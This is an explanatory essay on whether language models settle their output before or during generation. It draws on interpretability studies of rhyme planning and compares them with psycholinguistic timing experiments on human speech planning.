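# Do language models work out their output before they write it or while they write it?

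## What does it mean to compute an answer before writing it or while writing it?

A large language model is a program that continues text, adding one small piece at a time from left to right. The finished text does not show when the model computed its content. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It may have computed "rabbit" before it wrote "His" and then built a line that leads there, or it may have written six plausible words and looked for a rhyme only when the line was due to end.

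Psychologists ask the same question about human speakers. Researchers can ask it more precisely about a language model, because if they have the program they can inspect and change any number in the computation, then run the rest again.

### How a transformer generates text

Most of these models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an account of these mechanisms for non-experts. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and uses vectors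 of 8,192 numbers.

A token's position is its place in the sequence, and a hidden state is the vector that the model has at one position after one layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, but not later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector without using any other position. After the last layer, an output step turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is a forward pass. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

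The output step runs at every position, so the model also predicts a next token in the middle of the prompt, where the prediction isn't needed. The prediction at the last position of the prompt supplies the first token of the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that this is the only prompt position with access to the whole input. In the couplet, that position is the line break.

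Earlier hidden states do not depend on later tokens, so running the whole text through the model again for each new token would repeat the same computation. Programs avoid this by storing what attention needs from those states. At each layer, attention uses two projections of a hidden state h, a key W<sub>K</sub>h and a value W<sub>V</sub>h, in the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026). The key governs how much weight a later position gives to this one, and the value is the information passed to that later position. The stored keys and values of all past positions make up the KV cache. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes each step as (y, ΔC) = F(x, C), where the model F takes an input x and the cache C, and returns the next token y and new cache entries ΔC. On the first pass, x is the entire prompt and the cache is empty, while on every later pass x is only the token just written.

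Some systems save time by letting each step read only a selected part of the cache, as in the retrieval methods that *LouisKV* (2025) describes. With a full cache, though, the hidden states from before the output stay available for as long as the model writes. Later passes can read them, though they don't have to use them, and can add new states but can't change the existing ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that a language model, unlike a person, uses a fixed amount of processing for each token it produces. The word "a" in the couplet passes through as many layers as the word "rabbit". The model therefore always computes while it writes, but the point at which it settles the content can vary, and so can whether later passes read a stored result or derive it again. Later passes can do either because the cache holds both the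 prompt and anything the model has prepared from it. For example, the model can read "grab it" just as well near the end of the line as at the beginning.

### Layers, positions and written text

"Early" and "late" have more than one meaning in such a machine, because a computation can unfold in three different orders.

A model can carry out two steps of reasoning through the layers of a single forward pass, without writing a word between them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". To find the steps in between, they trained a substitute network to imitate the model and examined its components, called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", led to "Austin". When the researchers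 suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from the successes.

A computation can also span several positions. Attention in layer 21 reads the output of layer 20 at earlier positions, so a result that the model reaches in layer 20 at the line break is available from layer 21 upward at every later position. Attention carries information to later positions and higher layers, never to lower layers. This limits preparation, because if the model arrives at "rabbit" only in the top layer at the line break, no later position can read it, and it affects only the choice of the next token.

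The remaining route is written text. The chosen token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so it can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as the only way for information to flow from later layers to earlier ones. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measured the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can carry out between two pieces of readable text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they derived an upper bound of 11,322 + 20·log<sub>2</sub>T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662, of which the length of the text accounts for only 340. More positions let a transformer do more work in parallel, but they hardly increase the number of steps it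 can take in sequence without writing something down.

Other architectures lack this bottleneck. A recurrent network passes its state directly from one token to the next, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that its bound grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Some experimental models feed their final hidden state back in as input without turning it into a word. DiffusionGemma, the subject of *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), revises a whole block of tokens over up to 48 steps, though in practice it uses 12 to 16. "Before the first token" has no plain meaning for such a model, and the distinction between staged and continuous production applies only to models that write from left to right.

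All three orders apply to the pass that writes "rabbit". The pass computes through its own layers and can use the hidden states at "grab it" and at the line break. It can also use the words "His hunger was like a starving", which make a hungry animal likely even without any rhyme.

### Staged and continuous production

The pre-output computation is everything the model computes at positions 1 to n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. This includes the prediction of the first output token, which the model makes at position n. We write c for a property of the output, such as the last word of a line.

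Production is *staged* with respect to c if the hidden states of the pre-output computation settle the value of c and later forward passes only read it out. It is *continuous* with respect to c if those states do not settle it and the model works it out after output has begun. Psycholinguists call continuous production *incremental*.

Both definitions apply to a particular property of the output. A model could determine the rhyme word at the line break but the adjective "starving" only while writing the line. So the question of whether a model as a whole is staged or continuous is badly posed, though we can ask which properties it tends to determine early.

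"Settle" also has to mean more than "make predictable". If the program always takes the most probable token, the prompt and the model's weights fix the entire output before the first word appears, even if the model has no foresight. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its tokens far in advance from its internal states, yet the task requires no planning. This is why the definition of staged production requires the later passes to read c from the earlier states.

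When words are drawn at random, the states at the line break cannot contain the outcome of a later draw. They can at most favour one ending or a few. Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, which is far fewer candidates than all English words but still more than one. Settling on an ending is therefore probably best treated as a matter of degree.

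Researchers in this field more often speak of planning, and they usually mean something stricter than staged production. For Hanna and Ameisen, an internal representation must cause the model both to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). Writing "an" before "accountant" is a small case of backward planning, since the model must already represent the noun in some form to choose the right article. Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" and use it later, but it does not need "Austin" to write "is", so this would be staged production without backward planning.

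Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a test. They look for a feature that points to a future word when read through the model's own output step, and then suppress it. They count the case as planning only if this changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the future word, and removes the future word from the output. If a feature affects the word only at the position just before it, they call the case improvisation. An answer that is stored early but doesn't affect the words before it would fail their test for planning but would still count as staged. In verse, a staged word is more likely to be planned too, because a model that stored "rabbit" without steering the line toward it would often write nonsense.

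The last two cases are mixed. Content may be *prepared but not used*, as when the states at the line break contain the rhyme word, but at the end of the line the model goes back to "grab it" and derives the rhyme again. Or content may be *prepared, then revised*, as when the model starts out toward "habit", but a few words later the line it has written fits "rabbit" better. The old state stays in the cache unchanged, so revision has to come from new states at later positions that outweigh it. Randomly sampling a single unlikely word might be enough to trigger this. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that models retain information about correct continuations that they end up not writing. That information could support a revision, but the finding does not show that models use it.

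### What each possibility predicts

A researcher can distinguish the four possibilities with three experiments on the couplet. First, she can try to read the second line's last word from the model's state at the line break, before the model writes that line. Second, she can replace that state with one from a poem whose first line ends in a different sound. Third, she can leave the state at the line break unchanged and change only what later positions read from "grab it".

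| | Reading the line break | Replacing the state at the line break | Changing "grab it" for later positions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | The word that will end the line is readable | The line ends on the new sound | The ending stays as it was |
| Continuous | Nothing beyond a guess from the prompt | The ending stays as it was | The line ends on the new sound |
| Prepared but not used | The word that will end the line is readable | The ending stays as it was | The line ends on the new sound |
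| Prepared, then revised | A candidate is readable, sometimes the wrong one | The start of the line changes, the ending only sometimes | The ending may change, depending on what prompts the revision |

An experiment needs both reading and replacing. Reading alone does not distinguish staged production from unused preparation, since those two rows agree in the first column, and replacing alone does not distinguish unused preparation from continuous production. Revision is harder to detect than the rest, because a researcher has to follow the candidate from position to position and see it change from one word to another.

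A researcher has to be careful with the operation in the last column. If she changes the state at "grab it" in the lower layers, the altered state will also feed into the line break, and the ending may change even though production is staged. To prevent this, she has to block that path or change the state only in layers above those where it feeds into the line break.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that an intervention made directly before the final word can act on the output probabilities without passing through any plan. Such an intervention would change the rhyme under all four hypotheses, so evidence for staged production has to come from intervening at an earlier position, with several words still to be written.

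### Four tools for reading and changing hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a hidden state. Ma and Rui's probes predict the rhyme word that the model goes on to write. They compute softmax(Wh + b), which is one matrix multiplication converted into probabilities. If a probe does better than a sensible baseline on couplets it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about that word.

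The *logit lens* applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to produce a ranking of tokens, and it needs no training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and describes a 2023 refinement, the tuned lens, which first learns a correction for each layer.

*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one state taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that state was sufficient to change the answer.

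*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation. Ma and Rui compute this direction as the difference between the average hidden states for many prompts with one rhyme sound and for many with another. Lindsey and colleagues steer with features. They suppress the features for "rabbit" and "habit", strengthen the one for "green", and check whether the line ends differently.

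### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Probes and the logit lens show what information a state contains, while patching and steering give evidence about what the model does with it. The distinction matters because a model may not use information that a probe can read. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found that only one relied on the rhyme information at its line break, although probes could read such information there in several others.

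A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's later behaviour. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe may learn to do the task itself. If a hidden state records only the sound of "grab it", a capable probe could learn common rhymes for that sound from its training examples, and its success would then be weak evidence about the language model. Ma and Rui warn that the line break may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so carry a trace of it that no later computation uses. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do without a probe. They compress blocks of hidden states into a small set of codes and measure how much information the codes from before the output carry about later codes. This removes the probe's contribution, but it still measures only statistical dependence, which they decline to treat as a direct measure of planning.

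The logit lens can mislead in two ways. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the token ranked highest in a middle layer may disappear in later layers, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

Interventions are better evidence, but they have weaknesses too. Almost any large change to a hidden state will disturb the output, so Ma and Rui repeated their patches with a vector of zeros and with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the new rhyme. Their experiment leaves open whether the state at the line break normally guides the line or does so only when a researcher has patched it in. Steering too strongly tends to produce gibberish, and Nainani and colleagues do not count such cases as planning, even when the future word disappears.

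Negative results need as much caution. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote in the output, and steering with these features at the line break did not change the rhyme in any of the small models he tested. As he points out, this shows only that those features do not redirect the line from that position. The search would have missed a plan stored in some other form.

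## How do psychologists separate planning before speech from planning during speech?

Psychologists have to infer from timing when a speaker planned an answer, because they cannot swap a half-finished plan for another one, as a researcher can swap a hidden state in a model. They mostly use two measures. *Onset latency* is the time from the stimulus, such as a picture or a sum on a screen, to the first sound of the answer. *Duration* is the time from the first sound to the last. Neither has an obvious counterpart in a language model, which does the same amount of processing for every token.

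In the basic test, researchers make part of the task harder and check whether the latency or the duration grows. If only the latency grows, speakers did the extra work before they started. If the duration grows, they did some of the work while speaking, and stretched their words or paused to make time for it. If both grow, they did part of the work before starting and part afterwards.

In *A comparison of two procedures for verbal response time fractionation*, Hennessey and Kirsner used this logic to compare reading words aloud with naming pictures. People start reading a word aloud sooner than they start naming a picture, but rare words took longer to say when they were read than when they were used to name pictures. Hennessey and Kirsner reasoned that a reader can start speaking once the beginning of the word is clear, and then has to work out the remaining sounds while speaking.

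To speak fluently, people have to plan some of what they say before they start. *Syntactic flexibility and planning scope* reports that Dutch speakers produce 4.23 syllables a second in conversation. That leaves less than a quarter of a second for each syllable, while preparing a single word takes about 600 milliseconds (ms). Psychologists disagree about how much speakers prepare in advance.

"Seventy-seven" takes longer to say than "forty-two" whatever the speaker has planned, so durations are easiest to compare when the words are the same. Latencies are hard to measure for words that start with "p" or "t", because the first part of these sounds is silent. As Kawamoto, Liu and Kello (2015) point out in *The segment as the minimal planning unit in speech production*, a microphone registers the start of such words too late.

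### Staged and cascaded processing

Psychologists usually divide word production into steps. The speaker selects a word that fits the meaning, retrieves its sounds, and plans the movements of the mouth. Processing is staged if each step finishes before the next begins, and cascaded if a step passes on partial results before it finishes.

There is good evidence that adults cascade between the first two steps. According to *Cascaded processing develops by five years of age* (2025), speakers can begin to retrieve the sounds of several candidate words before they have selected one. But all of this can happen before the speaker says anything, so it doesn't show whether the cascade reaches articulation, where a speaker who is still struggling to choose a word would also say it differently.

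Cascading also differs slightly from incremental production. A speaker might finish planning "twenty" before saying it, which is staged processing of that word, but still plan "five" while saying "twenty". Experiments with sentences mostly test whether speakers plan later words while saying earlier ones, whereas experiments with single words test whether unfinished planning of a word affects how the speaker says it.

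### Delayed naming

In a delayed naming task, the speaker sees the stimulus but waits for a signal before speaking. If the speaker can complete a step during the wait and hold the result in memory, that step should add no time after the signal. Researchers attribute an effect to an early step if it disappears with the delay, and to a late step or to speaking itself if it remains.

*Using Rapid Invisible Frequency Tagging (RIFT) to Probe the Neural Interaction* applies this method. Participants named pictures while a word distracted them. A distractor with a related meaning, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, normally slows naming because the two words compete, and it did in a pretest where participants answered immediately. When participants answered after a delay, naming latencies were 505 ms with related distractors and 513 ms with unrelated ones, which is not a reliable difference.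 This suggests they had chosen a word while they waited.

This inference assumes that people use the wait to prepare and that the signal itself doesn't change how they speak. The second assumption is doubtful.

### Adding numbers aloud

Arithmetic suits these experiments because the researcher can make one digit of the answer harder to find than another. Brysbaert, Noël and Fias (1998) asked French and Dutch speakers to add a one-digit number to a two-digit number and say the result as fast as possible. French speakers say the tens first, as English speakers do, while Dutch speakers say the equivalent of "five and twenty" for 25. The French speakers began 56 ms sooner with 21 + 4 than with 4 + 21, while the Dutch speakers began 51 ms sooner with 4 + 21. When participants typed their answers, this difference disappeared and both groups were faster when the two-digit number came first, as expected,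 since speakers of both languages write the tens digit first.

Brysbaert and colleagues concluded that speakers start talking as soon as they know the first part of the number and work out the rest as they speak. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) tested whether speakers generally do this. If they do, an English speaker adding 21 and 66 should start saying the answer once they know the tens digit.

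The researchers analysed data from 96 students, who added pairs of two-digit numbers. A third of the students said only the sum, a third said it at the start of a sentence ("Fifty is the answer"), and a third said it at the end ("The answer is fifty"). The researchers varied the difficulty of the tens and units columns separately. A column was easy if its digits added up to less than 5 and hard if they added up to more than 5. "The answer is fifty" gives an incremental speaker the most time to plan while speaking, because "the answer is" is the same for every problem. The speaker could start at once and do the addition while saying those words.

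Speakers took about the same time to begin wherever the sum came in their answer. They took 2,299 ms when they said only the sum, 2,307 ms when it came first in the sentence and 2,281 ms when it came last. Hard-to-add tens digits delayed the start by about 200 ms and hard-to-add ones digits by about 270 ms in all three kinds of answer. When the problem required carrying, speakers took between 3,145 and 3,862 ms to begin, again regardless of the kind of answer.

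Ferreira and Swets summarize the durations in this experiment as unaffected by difficulty, though their measurements show some small differences. Speakers spent 30 ms longer on "the answer is" when the tens were easy, the opposite of what planning during speech would produce. They also spent 37 ms longer on the sum when the tens were hard, but those sums contained different digits, which may take longer to pronounce. When the problems required carrying, difficulty had no effect on duration. On the whole, the speakers had finished adding before they started speaking.

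In the second experiment, 50 other students had to respond before a shrinking bar on the screen ran out and a loud beep sounded, after 2 to 4 seconds. They all used the sentence with the sum at the end. Four pilot participants, free to choose any full sentence, had picked this one on all 448 trials. The table compares the two experiments on the problems they shared, which had two two-digit numbers and no carrying.

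| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average latency, sum at the end | 2,281 ms | 634 ms |
| Change in latency when the tens were hard | +203 ms | −6 ms (not reliable) |
| Change in latency when the ones were hard | +274 ms | +26 ms |
| Change in duration of "the answer is" when the tens were hard | −30 ms | +30 ms |
| Change in duration of "the answer is" when the ones were hard | +13 ms (not reliable) | +42 ms |

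The deadline cut the latency by more than 70%, and speakers still got 96% of the sums right. They now said "the answer is" more slowly when either column was hard. Those words are the same for every problem, so the digits can't explain the difference, and the speakers must have been adding as they spoke. The few hesitations fit this account, since 19 of the 21 in the analysed recordings came directly after "is", nearly all of them in problems with a hard ones column.

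The last digit of the sum still affected the latency, although it came at the end of the sentence. The effect was only 26 ms but reliable, and a 22 ms effect appeared in easier problems with a one-digit number. Speakers probably could not have started much sooner, since people take about 600 ms to read even a single word aloud. So even in a hurry, they looked ahead to the end of the sentence before starting it, and did the rest of the work while speaking.

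Ferreira and Swets conclude that incremental speech is a strategy people can adopt when they need it, not a requirement of the production system's structure. It is also efficient, since speakers under the deadline took about half a second longer to say the sentence but about a second less overall, including the silence before it. Without a deadline, they preferred the slower strategy of planning more before they spoke.

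The two experiments differed in more than the deadline, which weakens the comparison. In the first, the problem vanished as soon as the participant began to speak, so anyone who wanted to do the addition while talking had to remember the numbers. In the second, the problem stayed on the screen, which may explain some of the shift toward planning during speech. This doesn't affect the finding within the second experiment that the same speakers show both kinds of planning in the same sentences.

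In the second experiment, English speakers also did better when the two-digit number came first. They began about 12 ms sooner, a difference just short of significance, and said "the answer is" 32 ms faster. Ferreira and Swets point out that the difference in latency arises several syllables before the speaker reaches the number, so it can't come from starting to say the tens early. People may simply prefer to plan a number in the order in which they will say it, even when they finish planning before they speak. Brysbaert and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of tens and ones separately, so their experiment with French and Dutch speakers cannot rule out this preference.

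### Naming colours under pressure

If a deadline makes people calculate while talking, it might also make the choice of a single word affect how they pronounce it. Kello, Plaut and MacWhinney (2000) tested this in *The task dependence of staged versus cascaded processing* with the Stroop task, in which the word "blue" printed on a red rectangle makes it harder to say "red". According to *Lexical frequency effects on articulation*, the printed word matched the colour, conflicted with it or was neutral.

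The conflict lengthened the spoken colour names only when speakers were under extra pressure to answer fast. Kello and colleagues took this to mean that people can shift between a staged and a cascaded mode. They then built a small neural network that names colours, and reproduced both patterns by changing one parameter, the "gain", which controls how quickly information builds up in the network. A single mechanism is therefore enough to produce both patterns, though the model doesn't show that people have it.

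Later experiments cast doubt on the finding. In *Articulatory duration in single-word speech production*, Damian (2003) ran three kinds of naming task, including a Stroop task, each with and without a deadline. In every case, related words affected how quickly people began speaking but not how long they took to say the word. He concluded that thinking never influences a spoken word once it has begun. Kawamoto and colleagues interpret his data less strictly, citing longer spoken durations in his experiments when speakers knew the first sound in advance and had to meet a deadline.

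Goldrick, McClain and colleagues (2019), in *The influence of lexical selection disruptions on articulation*, disagree with both sides. They found that trouble selecting a word affects how people say it, but that pressure to respond doesn't make the effect larger. They conclude that the link between planning and articulation is more or less fixed. The trouble also seemed to help articulation in some respects.

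The evidence that people switch modes within a single word is therefore weak, and I would not rest much on the Stroop result alone.

A speaker also has more time to finish planning during a sentence than during a colour name. Under the deadline, speakers in the arithmetic experiment spent about three quarters of a second saying "the answer is" before they reached the sum, whereas a speaker who has begun to say "red" has almost no time left to keep deciding.

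### What a delay does not prepare

Romani, Silverstein and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of delay, length, and frequency on onset RTs and word durations*, used delayed naming and measured both latency and word duration to test whether speakers can prepare the movements for a whole word and store them until needed. If they can, a delay before speaking should shorten both the latency and the spoken word, because less planning would remain. If speakers plan the movements only as they make them, the delay should shorten only the latency.

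Eighteen young adults repeated words, read them aloud and named pictures. A signal to speak came either immediately or after a delay of 1 to 2 seconds. The researchers also tested CS, a 75-year-old man who, after a stroke, often needed several attempts to say a word, starting with a fragment and building up to the whole. Because he had such difficulty assembling words, he should gain more than most people from time to prepare. His wife, also 75, served as a comparison.

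The delay reduced latencies in every task for every participant, but it did not shorten the spoken words. In several conditions, the young adults' words became slightly longer. CS made about as many repeated attempts with a delay as without one.

After the wait, the young adults also took less time to say common words than rare ones of the same length, in all three tasks. The effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in duration in repetition and reading and 0.5% in picture naming. Romani and colleagues infer that people can prepare a word's sounds and hold them in memory, but work out the movements while speaking.

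One result fits this account less well. If speakers always plan the movements as they go, common words should also be shorter when people answer at once, but word frequency reliably affected duration only after a delay. Romani and colleagues suggest that the signal put speakers under pressure to start immediately, so they did some work while saying the word that they would normally have done beforehand. This would also explain why words grew longer.

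The explanation is plausible, but it creates a problem for delayed naming. If the signal moves work from before speech to during speech, an effect that appears after the wait may come from a step that normally happens earlier. The lack of any shortening is stronger evidence because it recurred across tasks and in a speaker who had much to gain.

### How far ahead speakers plan

Other experiments also find that people adjust how much they prepare. Wheeldon and Lahiri (1997), whose work Ferreira and Swets describe, had Dutch speakers answer questions in full sentences such as "I seek the water". When the speakers answered as quickly as possible, only the complexity of the first phonological word (a stressed word together with any unstressed words attached to it) affected how long they took to start speaking. When they prepared carefully, the complexity of the whole sentence affected this delay.

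Instructions have a similar effect on single words. Romani and colleagues cite an experiment by Holbrook, Kawamoto and Liu (2019), who told half of their participants to start as soon as possible and the other half to keep the word short. The participants told to start quickly began sooner when given the first sound in advance, but then took longer to say the word. Individuals also differ in how much they prepare. Schriefers and Teruel (1999) found signs that hasty speakers had prepared only the first syllable of a word when they began, while others had prepared both syllables.

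This flexibility makes it hard to determine the smallest unit a speaker must plan before starting. An influential theory by Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer put it at one complete phonological word. If so, long words should take longer to start than short ones. *Word length effects in object naming* (Meyer, Roelofs and Levelt, 2003) tested this prediction. Speakers started one-syllable names sooner than two-syllable names when each kind came in a separate block, but not when the two were mixed. This difference is hard to explain with a fixed unit, but a speaker who adjusts the criterion for starting could produce either result.

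Many researchers now favour the syllable as the smallest unit that speakers plan before they start talking, but Kawamoto and colleagues argue for a single consonant or vowel. In their main experiment, participants saw the first letter of a word for 600 ms before the other letters appeared. In 26.2% of trials, their lips or jaw began to move before the other letters appeared. Judged by sound alone, they started early in only 2.5% of trials. Participants who started early could not have planned the whole syllable, because they had seen only its first letter.

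Critics reply that speakers shape each sound to fit the next one, so they must know what comes next. Kawamoto and colleagues answer that speakers don't always make this adjustment. Participants adapted the "s" to the following vowel when they had to say either "spill" or "still", which share a vowel, but not when the choice was between "spill" and "spool".

The early movements show that people can begin with one sound, at least when an experimenter gives them that sound in advance. They are weaker evidence of what people normally do. What counts as beginning is also debatable, since Romani and colleagues accept that a waiting speaker can position the mouth for the first sound without having planned the movements for the word.

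At the other extreme, some planning covers a whole clause. Meyer (1996) had speakers produce sentences like "The dog is next to the flower" while they heard a distracting word. *Lexical Planning in People Who Stutter* reports that a distractor related in meaning to the second noun delayed the start of the sentence, so speakers had apparently begun to select "flower" before they said "the dog". According to Ferreira and Swets, a distractor that sounded like the first noun also had an effect, but one that sounded like the second did not. This suggests that speakers had prepared the sounds of only the first noun before they began the sentence.

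*Lexical Planning in Sentence Production Is Highly Incremental* disputes that speakers choose words so far ahead, and argues from recordings of brain activity for a much shorter range. Researchers commonly assume that speakers can plan the message, the idea behind the sentence, further ahead than they choose the words, but Konopka (2025) notes in *Scope of Message Planning* that it is unclear how much of the message speakers typically work out first.

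## Which of these human tests can be run on a language model?

Ferreira and Swets gave students sums like 21 + 22, where both columns are easy, and 45 + 34, where both are hard. Each hard column delayed the students by 200 ms or more. Timing a language model on the same sums would not be a comparable test. If two problems split into the same number of tokens, a standard transformer does the same number of multiplications and additions before the first token of either answer, so any difference in the time this takes comes from the machine it runs on. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea Gregor de Varda, who compared models with people at MIT, rejected processing time as a measure because it depends more on the hardware than on how much work the model does on a problem.

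A chatbot's response time is longer for hard questions because of text that the user may never see. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before their final answer, and its length varies by question. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 also routes each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, partly based on the request's complexity. Within one forward pass, the computation grows a little with the length of the text but not with its difficulty. The exceptions are "early exit" systems, which save time by stopping in a middle layer when confidence in the prediction is already high.

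Some researchers argue from this fixed amount of computation per token that language models don't plan at all. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), quoted in *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), hold that a system that takes constant time for each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. Maar and colleagues reply that a model could still plan using simple heuristics, as people do when they speak.

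### Where the assumptions fail

Spoken duration has no counterpart in a language model, for much the same reason as latency. How long people take to say a word depends partly on what they are about to say next. In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) measured how much the words after a given word help predict it, beyond what the words before it already do. In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", the words before "send" give little hint of it, but "through the mail" makes it much easier to guess. Speakers tend to shorten words that later words make predictable, which may be because they are already planning those later words.

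A researcher could compute the same measure for a model's text but would learn less from it. Tokens have no duration, so the only evidence left is the choice of word, which has two possible explanations. The model may have written "send" because it already represented the mail, or it may have written "through the mail" because it had already written "send".

Tests that use a delay are also awkward to run on a language model. Pausing the program between tokens doesn't change the next token, because the model computes nothing during the pause. To give the model more computation before it answers, a researcher has to add tokens, such as dots, numbers or the words "The answer is". A person can wait in front of a blank screen, but these tokens are extra input that could change the answer. For example, a row of dots after a sum may make another dot more likely, or make the text resemble a worksheet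 with blanks to fill in.

Delayed naming also assumes that speakers can hold a prepared word in memory, and Romani and colleagues used the task to study what that memory can hold. Human memory is limited and its contents fade, unlike the states in a full KV cache. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran (2023) note in *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* that transformers avoid human-like memory constraints. They use this to illustrate that better language models need not process language more as humans do.

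A language model still has access to the question while it writes its answer, as participants in the second experiment by Ferreira and Swets could still see the arithmetic problem. To imitate the first experiment, in which the problem disappeared, a researcher has to block attention from the output positions to the question's tokens.

A deadline like the one that made the students add while talking is the hardest condition to imitate. A researcher can tell a model to answer quickly, but each pass will still run through every layer. The researcher can instead limit how much text the model writes before its answer. Many reasoning models have an effort setting for this, but its effect varies a good deal. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's figures for its model V4.1-Flash. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the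 model writes about 2.5 times as many tokens. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, at three effort levels. On arithmetic, the setting barely changed how much the models wrote. Hu and Wang conclude that it acts as an upper limit, which short answers never reach.

Budget forcing is a blunter method that limits the reasoning to a set number of tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) used it to cut responses with reasoning to the same length as those without. On competition mathematics, a small 7-billion-parameter model did worse with shortened reasoning than with none. A shortened chain of thought may therefore be a poor stand-in for a hurried speaker, who can adjust the plan to the time available. Forbidding written reasoning and making the model begin its answer at once is probably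 the closest match to a deadline.

| Human measure | What it assumes | Nearest counterpart in a model | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset latency | Harder planning takes longer before speech starts | Changes across the layers of one pass, or the number of reasoning tokens before the answer | Every pass uses all the layers, and reasoning tokens are already output |
| Spoken duration | Speakers who are still planning stretch words or pause | Extra words, or a different choice of words | A token has no length, and a different word changes the input to later passes |
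| Delayed naming | Speakers can prepare while nothing else happens | Filler tokens between question and answer | The filler is input and may affect the answer by itself |
| Holding an answer in memory | A plan takes up limited memory and can fade | Hidden states in the KV cache | States do not fade, and the question stays readable beside them |
| Deadline | Pressure makes speakers start before the plan is complete | A ban or limit on written reasoning | The limit removes text, but each remaining pass does as much work as before |

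### Layers as a substitute for time

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for something like reaction time inside a single pass. All questions go through the same number of layers, but one answer may lead from an early layer onward and another only near the top. To trace this, they applied the logit lens at every layer ℓ and compared the first token of the correct answer with the first token of a tempting wrong one:

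Δ(ℓ) = log p<sub>ℓ</sub>(correct) − log p<sub>ℓ</sub>(tempting)

For example, a model asked for the capital of Illinois might favour Chicago, the largest city, in earlier layers and Springfield in later ones. Δ is negative in layers that favour Chicago and positive in those that favour Springfield.

The researchers derived two main measures from this curve. *Time to decision* is the layer from which Δ stays at zero or above, or the total number of layers if the model never favours the correct answer. *Change of mind* measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer before moving away from it. If m is the lowest value of Δ in any layer and L is the last layer, then

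change of mind = 0 if m ≥ 0, and otherwise min{0, Δ(L)} − m.

As an invented example, suppose Δ in a 40-layer model drops to −2 in layer 20, becomes positive in layer 30 and stays positive, ending at 1.5. The time to decision is 30 and the change of mind is 0 − (−2) = 2. If the preference for Chicago instead kept growing up to the last layer, the change of mind would be 0 and the time to decision would be 40.

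Hu and colleagues tested 18 language models, ranging from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, on capitals, animal categories, sentences involving gender stereotypes, and syllogisms. Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish. Change of mind did not follow this pattern for the syllogisms or the gender sentences. On the capitals, the medium-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting wrong city in its middle layers and the correct one later. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the correct one throughout.

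In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues compared such curves with records of people answering the same questions, including their accuracy and response times, how often they pressed backspace while typing a capital, and how far their mouse strayed toward the wrong animal category. The researchers also added two image models and a task of recognizing distorted pictures. Studies cited in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) had already found that people tend to answer logic problems faster when a model's final output strongly favors its top answer over the runner-up. Hu and colleagues therefore started with four measurements from the last layer and tested whether adding one from the whole curve improved their predictions of human behavior. In many cases it did, and the result held when they took the starting measurements from a middle layer instead.

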